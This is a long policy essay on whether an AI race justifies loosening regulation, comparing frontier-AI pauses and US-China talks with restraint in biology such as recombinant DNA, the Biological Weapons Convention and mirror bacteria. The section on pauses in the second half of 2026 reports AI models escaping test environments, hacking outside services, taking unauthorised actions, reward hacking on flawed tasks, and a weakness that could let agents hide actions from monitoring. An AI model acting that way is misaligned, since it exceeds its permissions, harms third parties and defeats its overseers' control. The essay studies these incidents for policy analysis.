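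It is hard to see how stopping the Utah bill could have affected a race with China. California already required large developers to publish a safety framework and report incidents, so most of the paperwork in Utah would have repeated that work. The stronger objection is that fifty slightly different versions would be expensive. The trade group CCIA makes this argument and estimates that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of this is tax revenue that its chief economist expects from faster adoption of AI, on his own assumptions. Neither the cost of duplicated rules nor the hoped-for revenue depends on competition with another country.

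Colorado weakened its law in May 2026, replacing a 2024 act on algorithmic discrimination while xAI and the Justice Department were challenging the act in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the replacement relies mainly on notices, and that the privacy group EPIC thinks it removes important testing requirements. The lawsuits explain the timing more directly than anything China did. Neither the act nor its replacement was designed to restrain the training of frontier models.

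Congress may now set a federal minimum and let states go further, the opposite of what the moratorium's supporters wanted. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, originally barred states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November one of its two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, published a plan to let stricter state laws stand. A federal minimum would prevent the most permissive state from setting the standard. Democrats won both chambers in November and take over in January, but the bill is unfinished and its Republican sponsor has not yet accepted the changes.

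### Europe's delay and Anthropic's new pause rule

The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems to December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. The European Commission said it proposed the delay because the technical standards companies need to comply were late. At the time, it was also campaigning to make Europe more competitive, and the AI action plan it had published a few months earlier was meant to make the continent a global leader in AI.

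The European Commission would have had a reason to postpone the duties on high-risk AI even if Europe had no rivals, because a company cannot easily show that a hiring system meets an unfinished standard. Competition may explain why the Commission chose to postpone the duties instead of issuing temporary guidance, but both motives favored delay, so we cannot tell from the delay how much each mattered. The postponed duties cover uses such as recruitment, credit and medical devices. Postponing them did not suspend the separate duties on frontier models, so the delay is a poor example of a race loosening the rules on the most dangerous AI.

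Anthropic's change is more revealing because its rule now depends on how far ahead of competitors it is. Its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy describes the safeguards its models need. The company had promised to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate, but a revision that took effect in February 2026 dropped that promise for cases where Anthropic lacks a significant lead.

The wording shows that Anthropic now treats a rival's position as a reason to continue, but not that losing ground to a particular competitor caused the rewrite. A pause would also reduce the company's revenue and investors' confidence, so it had reasons to prefer a weaker promise even without a race. If Anthropic paused when it had a large lead and inadequate safeguards, that would support the explanation that only competition had kept it from pausing before.

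A rule like this has a flaw when several companies adopt it. Suppose three developers are within a month of one another, and each promises to pause only if it is at least three months ahead. None of them will pause, however dangerous their models become, even though all three might prefer to stop together. This is the assurance game with an added condition that rules out pausing when the race is closest.

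### Does loosening the rules help a country win?

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the idea that countries must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He accepts for the sake of argument that there is a race, and asks whether deregulation would make the winner safer. He argues that it would only if three things were true: a faster country would keep its lead, regulation would slow it down considerably, and the lead would improve its security overall.

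On the first, he notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. If advantages disappear that quickly, a country gives up lasting protections for a lead of only a few months. This is a serious objection to any policy that assumes permanent dominance. But a small gap in measured performance need not mean a small gap in every skill. Two models could score nearly the same on a general test even if only one can break into a well-protected computer.

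Second, Abiri argues that good rules often help innovation. Clear duties reduce uncertainty about liability, and research he cites on environmental regulation finds that effects on competitiveness are generally small. The analogy has limits, because car makers had years to redesign their engines, while AI safeguards can impose large burdens immediately. When OpenAI extended its monitoring of models in August 2026, it estimated the overhead at roughly 20 per cent of the computing power it was monitoring. That is a substantial overhead, but it would not obviously cause a developer to lose a race.

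Abiri uses his strongest language about the third assumption. He expects deregulation to spread tools for disinformation in the near term and for biological weapons later, and eventually to push developers into releasing systems they cannot control. His claim that deregulation would "guarantee" this last outcome is stronger than his argument supports, because companies can adopt safeguards voluntarily and a government can relax one rule while keeping another. His point that a country's own loosely regulated models can harm it is more defensible. A weapon design from an American model would be just as dangerous to Americans even if that model outperformed its Chinese competitors.

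He thinks the Regulation Sacrifice persists because it suits powerful people. OpenAI told the US government in 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google said policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition. Both companies stood to gain from lighter regulation, which is a reason to check their claims but doesn't prove them false.

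Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge, questions the race itself. Abiri cites his 2025 manuscript, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, among the works that challenge the picture of a zero-sum arms race. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, the main reason for the sacrifice disappears. Abiri's own argument needs different evidence and still applies if Ó hÉigeartaigh is wrong.

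A fiction of this kind could also become true. Suppose American officials wrongly believe that China is racing, and therefore spend more, relax their rules and restrict exports. Chinese officials would then see a rival preparing to win and might respond in kind, which the Americans would take as confirmation. Nobody could easily tell afterwards whether the Americans had been right at the start.

### The case for staying ahead of China

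The best argument for an American lead in AI holds even if the lead is temporary. Some capabilities, most clearly cyberattack, are dangerous even if a rival has them for only a few months. OpenAI reports in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its Astra model found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them to run commands on the underlying computer. An intelligence service that had such a model before anyone else could read other countries' secrets and prepare to disable their power grids.

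Suppose a model of this kind can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and defenders can fix 200 a month. If defenders get the model three months before a hostile government does, they can fix 600 of the flaws first. If the hostile government gets it three months earlier, it can exploit all 1,000 for those three months. In this case, a lead that "evaporates in months", as Abiri puts it, would still matter a great deal.

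In 2025 Vice President J.D. Vance warned that authoritarian governments had stolen AI and used it for surveillance, espionage and their armed forces. If AI eventually gives one state a decisive military advantage, people in other countries would have good reason to care whether voters can remove that state's leaders. A lead could also give a careful developer time to take precautions, as in the race models.

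These are good reasons to want to be ahead, but they do not show that safety rules should be dropped. In the example of the 1,000 flaws, a 30-day review before release would use one month of the three-month lead. If defenders had the model during that month, they could begin repairs immediately, and the review would not delay them. The lead would not improve safety if the developer always used it to move further ahead. National security is also a reason for stricter protection against theft, because a rival that steals a model gains the capability without doing the work.

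### Whether both countries want the same thing

China's government has publicly stated general aims for AI. A 2017 plan by the State Council, the Chinese cabinet, set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The council's 2025 "AI Plus" plan mainly emphasises using AI throughout industry, science and public services. OpenAI and some other American developers, by contrast, say they are trying to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that could do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The Chinese company DeepSeek has stated the same aim.

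China's published plans mostly describe using AI in factories and hospitals, which fits a contest over economic strength better than a race to build one dominant system. If that is China's main aim, both countries can gain at once, and being a few months behind matters little. A few months could be decisive if both governments expect one system to give its owner lasting power over everyone else, and much of the American case for speed rests on that assumption.

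Published plans are incomplete evidence. A military programme would not appear in them, and a government that intends to spread AI through its economy may change its mind as the technology improves. Chip purchases are incomplete evidence too. American officials approved 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, two large Chinese technology companies, which could use them to train more capable models or to run existing ones for millions of customers.

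The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that Chinese regulators used enforcement against internet platforms to push large companies towards core technologies such as AI. If so, strict regulation of platforms served China's technological ambitions, and the contrast between a regulated West and an unregulated China is too simple. China also has binding rules for public AI services, while the US federal government relies on invitations and occasional orders. However, neither set of rules is much of an obstacle to a company that only wants to train a model.

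### When the leading companies paused

Incidents in the second half of 2026 tested whether companies in a race will stop voluntarily. In July, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to examine its own tests, and on 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute described another incident, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test.

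Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the three July incidents to poor security and the models' behaviour. An outside partner's test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet. The models had been told the environment was simulated, and may have explained away signs that it was real. They were also willing to cause harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

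Anthropic also described how speed had affected its precautions. In reinforcement learning, a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks, and a badly designed task can reward cheating. By spring 2026 the company was producing these tasks faster than it could vet them. It froze changes to them for about a month in April and found problems in more than 10 per cent of the tasks.

Anthropic's researchers later trained a model on 80 sets of tasks that allowed cheating, to see what such flaws could do. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. Before this training, the same model did not misbehave to that degree. The experiment supports the claim that flawed training can make a model more dangerous. In its own account, Anthropic links more flaws to a faster pace but does not attribute that pace to fear of a rival. Customer demand or the company's own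 ambitions could have caused it.

The table lists the main pauses.

| Company | What it stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Several weeks, longer for some tasks |
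| Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | Resumed by 31 August |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models, after a second escape in September | Until 1 October |

These stops were partial, and OpenAI continued smaller training runs and product work during the summer. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it attributed its slowdown to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its own safety framework. No law required it to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company told the US administration of its plans voluntarily. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level and said it would soon release the model with limits on its most advanced cyber abilities.

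In September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training again. It resumed on 1 October after tightening security and cutting off internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes that Anthropic's pause overlapped with OpenAI's, but Anthropic was responding to its own incidents. Information did spread between the two companies, as one's disclosure led the other to look for the same problem and strengthen its defences. Other developers, including Google and xAI, kept announcing new models while OpenAI had training on hold, but this competition did not prevent OpenAI from pausing.

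A simple race model, in which every developer loses by stopping alone, therefore predicts too little caution, because stopping was sometimes in the company's own interest. Hacking another company exposes a developer to lawsuits, investigations and lost customers, so the developer bears part of the harm itself. Suppose a developer is three months ahead and values each month of lead at $1 billion. A two-week pause costs it about $500 million. If the pause reduces the chance of an incident that would cost the company $10 billion from 10 to 2 per cent, it saves an expected $800 million, and the developer should pause even if every rival continues.

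The result changes when most of the harm falls on others or the pause must last much longer. At the same $1 billion a month, a six-month stop would cost $6 billion and last twice as long as the lead. These companies paused for days or weeks while they repaired specific weaknesses. Nobody has yet seen whether one would stop for a year because it did not know how to make a model safe. The August pauses did not depend on Anthropic's new rule about a significant lead, because the company stopped only selected work and kept developing its models.

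Anthropic distinguishes a company's decision to slow down from an industry-wide system to prevent a race to the bottom, and says the system should be verifiable. A pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems shows why that is difficult. In October METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported that they had found weaknesses during the review earlier in the year, including one that could have allowed agents to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. A competitor deciding whether it was safe to wait would have had even less information than the reviewers.

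## When countries have held back risky biology

The AI companies that paused in 2026 did so for weeks at most, mainly for their own reasons. Biologists and governments have tried together to limit risky research, in one case for half a century.

### Why one country can undo the restraint of the rest

The economist Scott Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) studies global public goods, which benefit every country whether or not it helped provide them. These goods differ in whose effort they depend on. A single best effort is enough to deflect an asteroid, since one country with the right technology can save all the others. Limiting climate change depends on total effort, so small countries hardly affect it. A review of the book names Monaco and Montenegro as countries whose cooperation the world could do without. Eradicating polio depends on the weakest contributor, because a virus that survives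 in one country can spread back to the rest.

Suppose ten countries each contribute 10 units of effort, and then one cuts its contribution to 2. The largest contribution is still 10, and the total falls only from 100 to 92. But the smallest contribution falls by 80 per cent, and so does any benefit that depends on it.

Barrett's separate chapter on mutual restraint covers agreements on what states should not do. But restraint from dangerous research also depends on the weakest contributor when a single lapse is enough to cause the harm. If nineteen countries ban mirror bacteria and a laboratory in a twentieth creates and releases them, the nineteen bans will not have prevented the harm.

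The risk of accidents with ordinary pathogens depends partly on everyone's combined effort, since closing some flu laboratories reduces the risk even if others continue. The comparison with polio fits best when an organism could spread everywhere and nobody could remove it, or when anyone could copy a published method.

### What makes an agreement likely to last

Consider a government that has promised not to do some kind of research. Breaking the promise would bring it a gain of g. It believes the research has a probability p of causing a disaster, which would cost it L. Other countries have a probability d of catching it, and would then impose a penalty of S. The government does better by keeping its promise if

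g < pL + dS

Suppose a government would gain 10 by not complying, but would run a 1 per cent risk of a disaster in which it would lose 500. The expected loss is 5, which leaves a net gain of 5. If the penalty for being caught is 20, inspectors would need a better than 25 per cent chance of catching the government to deter it. The government would comply without any inspections if the gain were only 4, or if it put the risk of disaster at 3 per cent.

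A government that thinks the research is perfectly safe is harder to deter, because inspectors would need more than a 50 per cent chance of catching it. Every government capable of the work therefore has to believe it is dangerous, even if average belief in the danger is high.

An agreement is also less likely to hold when more countries are capable of the research. If each country has an independent 2 per cent chance of breaking the agreement in a given decade, the chance that all of them comply for that decade is 94 per cent with three countries, 67 per cent with 20, and 13 per cent with 100.

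An agreement should therefore be easiest to keep when cheating brings small gains, few actors could cheat, they all believe in the danger, and the parties can check on one another. These conditions can partly replace one another. For example, an agreement needs fewer inspections when no one wants to break it. But inspections also reassure governments that will hold back only if they trust their rivals to do the same, as in the assurance game.

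### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA technology lets scientists join genes from different organisms. As it emerged in the 1970s, scientists called for a pause until they could assess the risks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* (2025). The pause began in 1974. In 1975, participants in an international meeting at Asilomar, California, agreed that the research should continue under strict guidelines, a decision that influenced NIH's safety guidelines. The United States and Britain both drew up rules for the work and later relaxed them.

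Most conditions favoured agreement. The technique was new, so few laboratories could use it. A scientist who waited could still do the experiment later, and would lose little ground if rivals waited too. There were no inspectors, but scientists gain credit by publishing, and publishing a forbidden experiment would have revealed the breach.

The scientists only had to agree that nobody yet knew whether the research was dangerous. That uncertainty was a good enough reason for a short pause, but it would have been a much weaker reason for a permanent ban. Genetic engineering went on to produce human insulin and many other drugs, so companies would have had a strong incentive to break a permanent ban or move to a country without one.

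A pause in research gives people time to assess a danger, but they may still disagree when it ends. Flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in 2012 after the H5N1 ferret experiments, and two years later scientists were still openly divided.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention is a permanent ban, and was the first treaty to ban a whole class of weapons. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union were the first to sign it, on 10 April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975, according to Forsal's *Broń biologiczna zagraża całemu światu. Czy Rosja storpeduje konferencję w Genewie?*. By the end of 2022 it had 184 parties, and only Israel and eight small countries in Africa and Asia had not joined, according to Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Einigung auf Expertengruppe zur Stärkung der Biowaffenkonvention*.

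The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme despite having signed it. In 1979, four years after the treaty came into force, anthrax leaked from one of the programme's plants, at Sverdlovsk. Even a severe penalty does little to deter a government that has almost no chance of being caught. The Soviet case also shows that a government can want a dangerous capability badly enough to endanger its own citizens.

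Inspections would have been difficult, because a laboratory that grows bacteria for vaccines may also be able to grow them for weapons. Suppose inspectors visit 5,000 laboratories, one of which secretly makes weapons. They have a 90 per cent chance of recognising it, but they wrongly suspect 2 per cent of the innocent ones. They would then suspect about 100 innocent laboratories and at most one guilty one.

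If inspectors visit the suspected laboratories again, with the same accuracy and with mistakes independent of those in the first round, about two innocent laboratories will remain under suspicion. There is an 81 per cent chance that the guilty one will too. Inspections can therefore work, but only if governments let inspectors return and look closely, which could expose trade secrets or legitimate defence research. Inspectors would also miss any laboratory whose existence a government had hidden.

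In the 1990s, governments began to negotiate a legally binding protocol to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, and the talks stopped. Governments had disagreed about export controls as well as verification. Most accepted that export controls helped keep weapons from spreading, but some thought suppliers applied them unfairly.

After about twenty years of deadlock, the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group in December 2022 to consider stronger measures, including verification. At the same meeting, Russia repeated its claim, for which it had produced no evidence, that the United States and Ukraine were running secret weapons laboratories. Inspections might also help an innocent country answer such accusations.

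The working group decides by consensus, so any party can block an agreement. If each of 184 parties had only a 0.5 per cent chance of objecting, independently of the others, they would reach consensus about 40 per cent of the time. In practice, governments can improve the odds by trading concessions, but they can also hold up agreement on one subject to gain something on another.

The group's seventh session ended in December 2025 without a final report, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). By the end of the ninth, in August 2026, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of the text. That figure overstates how close they were to success, because the chair had set aside some of the most divisive subjects. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) also explains that delegates can withdraw their consent to any part if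 they do not approve the whole. Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States questioned the term "legally-binding" in the discussion of verification.

The group scheduled its last session for 7 to 11 December 2026, ahead of a conference of all the parties in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without an agreement the process "risks imploding". The draft would create one body for scientific advice, another for international cooperation, and a further working group to discuss verification. Even if adopted in full, it would not introduce inspections.

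The treaty has still had a better record than its weak enforcement might suggest. Many people feared that biological weapons would become widespread, but they have not, and CBW Events gives the treaty much of the credit. Another explanation is that most armed forces see little use for weapons that act slowly and could infect their own soldiers. Both explanations could be true, since a ban without inspections is most likely to restrain governments that are only mildly tempted to break it.

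### Mirror bacteria

Scientists warned of the dangers of mirror organisms as early as 1992, according to *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026), but research funders later saw mirror cells as an interesting challenge. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded about $4 million to researchers who hoped to build them. Chinese and European funders supported related work.

In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries, including China and the United States, published a warning in *Science*, with a 299-page technical report. They urged that nobody create mirror bacteria, even with built-in safeguards against escape, unless compelling evidence showed that mirror life would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Several of them had once hoped to create mirror life. One, Katarzyna Adamala, told *Scientific American* that she could list the steps needed to build a mirror cell, and that none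 depended on a breakthrough that might never happen.

Those steps are still hard. Nobody can yet build even an ordinary living cell from non-living parts, which would probably have to come first. Ireland reports an estimate of 10 to 30 years for mirror life. According to the technical report, creating it within a decade would take an effort on the scale of the Human Genome Project. The Congressional Research Service puts that project's cost at nearly $3.8 billion. *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman, 2025) suggests that a concerted effort costing $500 million to $1 billion might speed up the work.

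Either sum is too much for a university laboratory but affordable for several governments and some companies. The number of capable actors is therefore small, but it will probably grow. If the cost started at $1 billion and halved every three years, it would be about $31 million after 15 years.

Cuéllar and colleagues think restraint should be easier with mirror bacteria than it was with nuclear weapons. When governments first discussed controlling atomic energy at the United Nations in 1946, the United States had already used two atomic bombs, and other countries could see the advantage of having their own. Nobody has mirror bacteria, and most experts see little benefit in them. Cuéllar and colleagues also don't know of anyone trying to make them.

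Support for restraint grew during 2025. Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety reviewed the warning and supported its main findings. At a conference at Asilomar fifty years after the original meeting, researchers, funders and policymakers signed an appeal against creating mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, and several American funders said they would not pay for the work. In *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026), the synthetic biologist John Glass said that "pretty much everyone agrees".

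Much of this agreement rests on the same technical report, so it is less independent than it looks. The people who wrote it have also organised meetings through the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which asked the US National Academies to hold a workshop on the subject. The German review is better evidence than another signature would be, because a separate group of experts checked the reasoning.

### Where binding law is missing

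The 2025 statements are not binding. UNESCO's committee can recommend a moratorium but cannot impose one. The main British research funder has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. Some of the scientists behind the *Science* warning wrote in Think Global Health that self-restraint is not enough and that governments must turn these concerns into lasting policy.

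The U.S. government has gone further by barring federal money for creating mirror organisms. But neither this ban nor the rest of its July 2026 policy stops a company from using private money.

The Biological Weapons Convention would prohibit mirror bacteria made as weapons, but a company that wanted to use them to make drugs could claim a peaceful purpose. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have discussed using the convention to ban mirror cells outright. The convention's members would probably have to approve such a ban by consensus, and they have struggled to reach consensus on much less ambitious measures.

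Lawmakers would also have to decide which earlier steps to forbid. The most disputed is making a mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the structure that builds proteins in a cell. It could make mirror-image drugs without any living organism, but building one would also bring scientists closer to making mirror bacteria. Some scientists think nobody should build one, WHO notes. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, would prefer that nobody did, but told Ireland he could accept it if nobody then put the ribosome into a cell.

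### Who might still try

*A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a RAND report by Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), gives three reasons why somebody might go ahead anyway. They might reject the warning, believe they could control the organisms, or want a biological weapon. In the formula above, people with either of the first two reasons think p is low, and people with the third think g is high. A treaty that only expressed its members' shared fears would not deter any of these people.

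The report recommends that the United States rule out creating mirror life even if it suspects another country of trying. A government that expects its rival to go ahead usually has a reason to join the race, but here it has almost none because a second mirror bacterium would not protect anyone from the first.

A government that feared a rival's programme might still start secret research into defences, which outsiders could mistake for an attempt to build the organism. Kalra and colleagues therefore favour openness and early cooperation with China, and warn that an agreement limited to American allies could provoke the competition it was meant to prevent.

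It is unclear how countries would check on one another. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* calls for screening orders of synthetic DNA and RNA. Companies already sell short strands of mirror DNA, so their records could reveal a customer with an unusual interest in them. But screening would miss a government that made its own. Mirror DNA also has legitimate uses, so investigators would face false alarms, as weapons inspectors do.

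### Is the danger too speculative for a ban?

Some researchers think it is unwise to call for a moratorium on mirror life so long before anyone has shown that it is possible or dangerous. *Mirror Life*, an essay on the Rogue Scholar website, argues that earlier calls to ban new technologies warned of disasters that never happened, while the technologies proved beneficial. It recommends adaptive governance, in which scientists continue their research while regulators watch closely and build safeguards.

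The history is hard to interpret because the record would look much the same whether the rules that followed Asilomar prevented accidents or the research was safe all along. But the critics are right that parts of the case against mirror bacteria are untested. Computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work against them, while the evidence that they would evade the immune system is less certain. For example, immune systems recognise foreign cells partly by sugar chains called glycans, whose handedness varies between species. Fady thinks laboratories could test the question fairly easily without bringing mirror life closer.

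Adaptive governance works when problems start small and regulators have time to respond. Kalra and colleagues expect few reliable warning signs with mirror life, and fear that by the time the first experiment succeeds, it could already be too late to prevent the harm. This is a good reason not to rely on adaptive governance for mirror organisms themselves, even if regulators handle most other new biology step by step.

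Someone who thinks the warning is probably wrong can also support a ban. If there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that escaped mirror bacteria would spread as feared and kill a tenth of humanity, the expected toll of an escape is still 800,000 deaths. To justify that risk, the bacteria would have to save more than 800,000 lives that chemically made mirror molecules could not. People could use the same reasoning against almost any research by imagining a large enough disaster, so it should carry weight only when scientists can explain how the disaster would happen and the benefits look small, as is the case here.

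The other worry is that a ban would spread to useful mirror molecules. WHO says that these molecules are not a focus of concern, and Cuéllar and colleagues believe governments can prevent mirror bacteria without unduly hindering work on them. This reply is convincing if the ban covers only the organisms, but less so if it extends to mirror ribosomes, which some drug researchers want as a cheaper way to make the molecules. Regulators can also misjudge what to restrict, as NIH's pause on tuberculosis projects suggests.

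### Scoring the three cases

These scores are rough judgments. The scores for mirror bacteria reflect a time when nobody can make them, so a promise not to make them requires little sacrifice. The promise will be harder to keep once the work becomes feasible.

| Condition | Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Biological weapons, since 1975 | Mirror bacteria, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small gains from defecting | Good: a pause only delayed the work | Mixed: most governments saw little use for the weapons, but the Soviet Union wanted them | Good, except for anyone who wants a weapon |
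| Few capable actors | Good: the technique was new | Poor: many countries have the skills | Good for now, but likely to worsen |
| Shared belief in the danger | Mixed: scientists agreed that the risks were unknown | Mixed: nearly every country joined, but some still saw military value | Fairly good among experts, with some dissent |
| Workable verification | Fair: publication would expose a breach | Poor: no inspections | Poor: no agreed system |
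| Outcome so far | Research resumed under guidelines | Weapons did not become widespread, but the Soviet Union cheated on a large scale | No known attempt to create them, and no binding international ban |

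## Agreements to slow or limit frontier AI

As of December 2026, no international agreement limited how capable an AI system could be. Frontier AI is also a poorer candidate for lasting restraint than mirror bacteria, because breaking an agreement could bring enormous gains and the people able to build the systems disagree about the danger. Governments and companies have so far agreed to talk, warn one another and hire auditors. Researchers have designed much stronger agreements, but no government has adopted one.

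### What the United States and China have agreed

In May 2026 Donald Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed in Beijing to begin an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*. Officials held the first session in September during trade talks, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. At a summit in Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to make the dialogue regular and to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost the same, except that the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.

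Neither text requires anyone to slow AI development, or to limit or disclose a model. The dialogue commits the United States and China to "exchange views on risks and benefits". The channel commits them to even less until they decide its purpose. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody has said which incidents are serious enough to use the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

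Such incidents already cross borders. Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA, the American state broadcaster. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that Washington and Beijing would each first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they pass a report on to each other, and would probably need technical staff to do it. Under California's rule, companies report only to the state, so Washington could promise to warn Beijing about an incident and then not hear of it in time.

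A warning is also useful only to the extent that the other government believes it. For example, an AI agent might disable part of China's power grid, and Chinese officials might think an accident and a deliberate attack equally likely. If they expect Washington to call after 90 per cent of accidents and after 30 per cent of attacks, to disguise them, a call raises their estimate of the probability of an accident from 50 to 75 per cent. If they expect Washington to call just as often in either case, a call doesn't change their estimate.

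Before the next summit, in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences. Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November. Xi called for the countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Trump announced that they had agreed to "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be, when officials would negotiate them or how they would apply.

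In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent described a more specific understanding that no major military operation should start without human involvement, and presented it as one of the trip's main achievements. But it appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and China's account of the meeting mentions human control of AI but not weapons. Xi and President Joe Biden had agreed in 2024 that humans must decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The new understanding covers more operations, but it is unclear whether a commander would have to approve every strike or could approve a whole campaign once. An officer with seconds to respond might approve whatever the machine recommends.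 Even perfect compliance would not limit how capable either country's systems become.

Meanwhile the two countries have kept competing. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on remote access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected. Chris McGuire, a former US national security official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most that relations now allow. Trump said in September that America was "not going to be putting on brakes", and his change of tone since then is weak evidence that more is possible. He and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

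### The White House accord and the United Nations

Six American companies have made more concrete promises. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX have signed the White House accord, a voluntary agreement that no court can enforce. At a meeting on 3 December they set dates for parts of it, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By the end of 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce how it will check that its models do not enter computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027. By then, the companies also "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance.

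These commitments set no limit on capability and no level of risk at which work must stop, so a company could meet every deadline and still train the most dangerous model it knows how to build. They also let the company hire its own auditor, which means it can replace one it finds too strict. The accord may still be useful, because an auditor with real access could find problems the company had missed, and a later law could make the same checks compulsory. No Chinese company has signed it, so it gives American developers no assurance about their foreign rivals.

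The United Nations also works by persuasion. In 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess the evidence on AI, and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance where governments can discuss it. The panel can report that a danger is growing, but neither body can inspect a laboratory or forbid an experiment. The United States opposes giving any international body such powers. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote after the September summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

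### Designs for stronger agreements

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify countries whose AI rules meet a common standard. The governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that fears AI could cause human extinction, has proposed a treaty to cap the computing used to train AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) relies instead on the threat of sabotage.

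| Design | Who must take part | What somebody checks | What happens to a defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification | Countries with large markets, and those that supply chips | Each country's rules, and whether it enforces them | It loses trade in AI products and chips |
| Training cap | The United States and China, then every country with many AI chips | Where the chips are and what they compute | It faces sanctions and, if these fail, possibly force |
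| Deterrence | Nobody has to sign, but rivals must be able to spy on and sabotage one another | Signs that a rival is close to AI that would let it dominate the others | Rivals disrupt or destroy the project |

### Certifying countries

Trager and colleagues propose that governments first agree on minimum standards for civilian AI. A new international organisation would then examine each country's oversight and leave national regulators to examine companies, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization audits how countries supervise their airlines. Members would ban imports of products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. Certification could depend on enforcing these bans, so a member that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk losing its own.

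Suppose a country gains $4 billion a year from loose rules and earns a 10 per cent profit on the $50 billion of AI products it exports to members each year. If all members banned those products, it would lose $5 billion a year, so it would adopt the standard. If members that buy 30 per cent of those exports ignored the ban, it would lose only $3.5 billion a year and would keep its loose rules. The organisation therefore needs most large buyers to join from the start, although each of them would lose a supplier by enforcing the ban.
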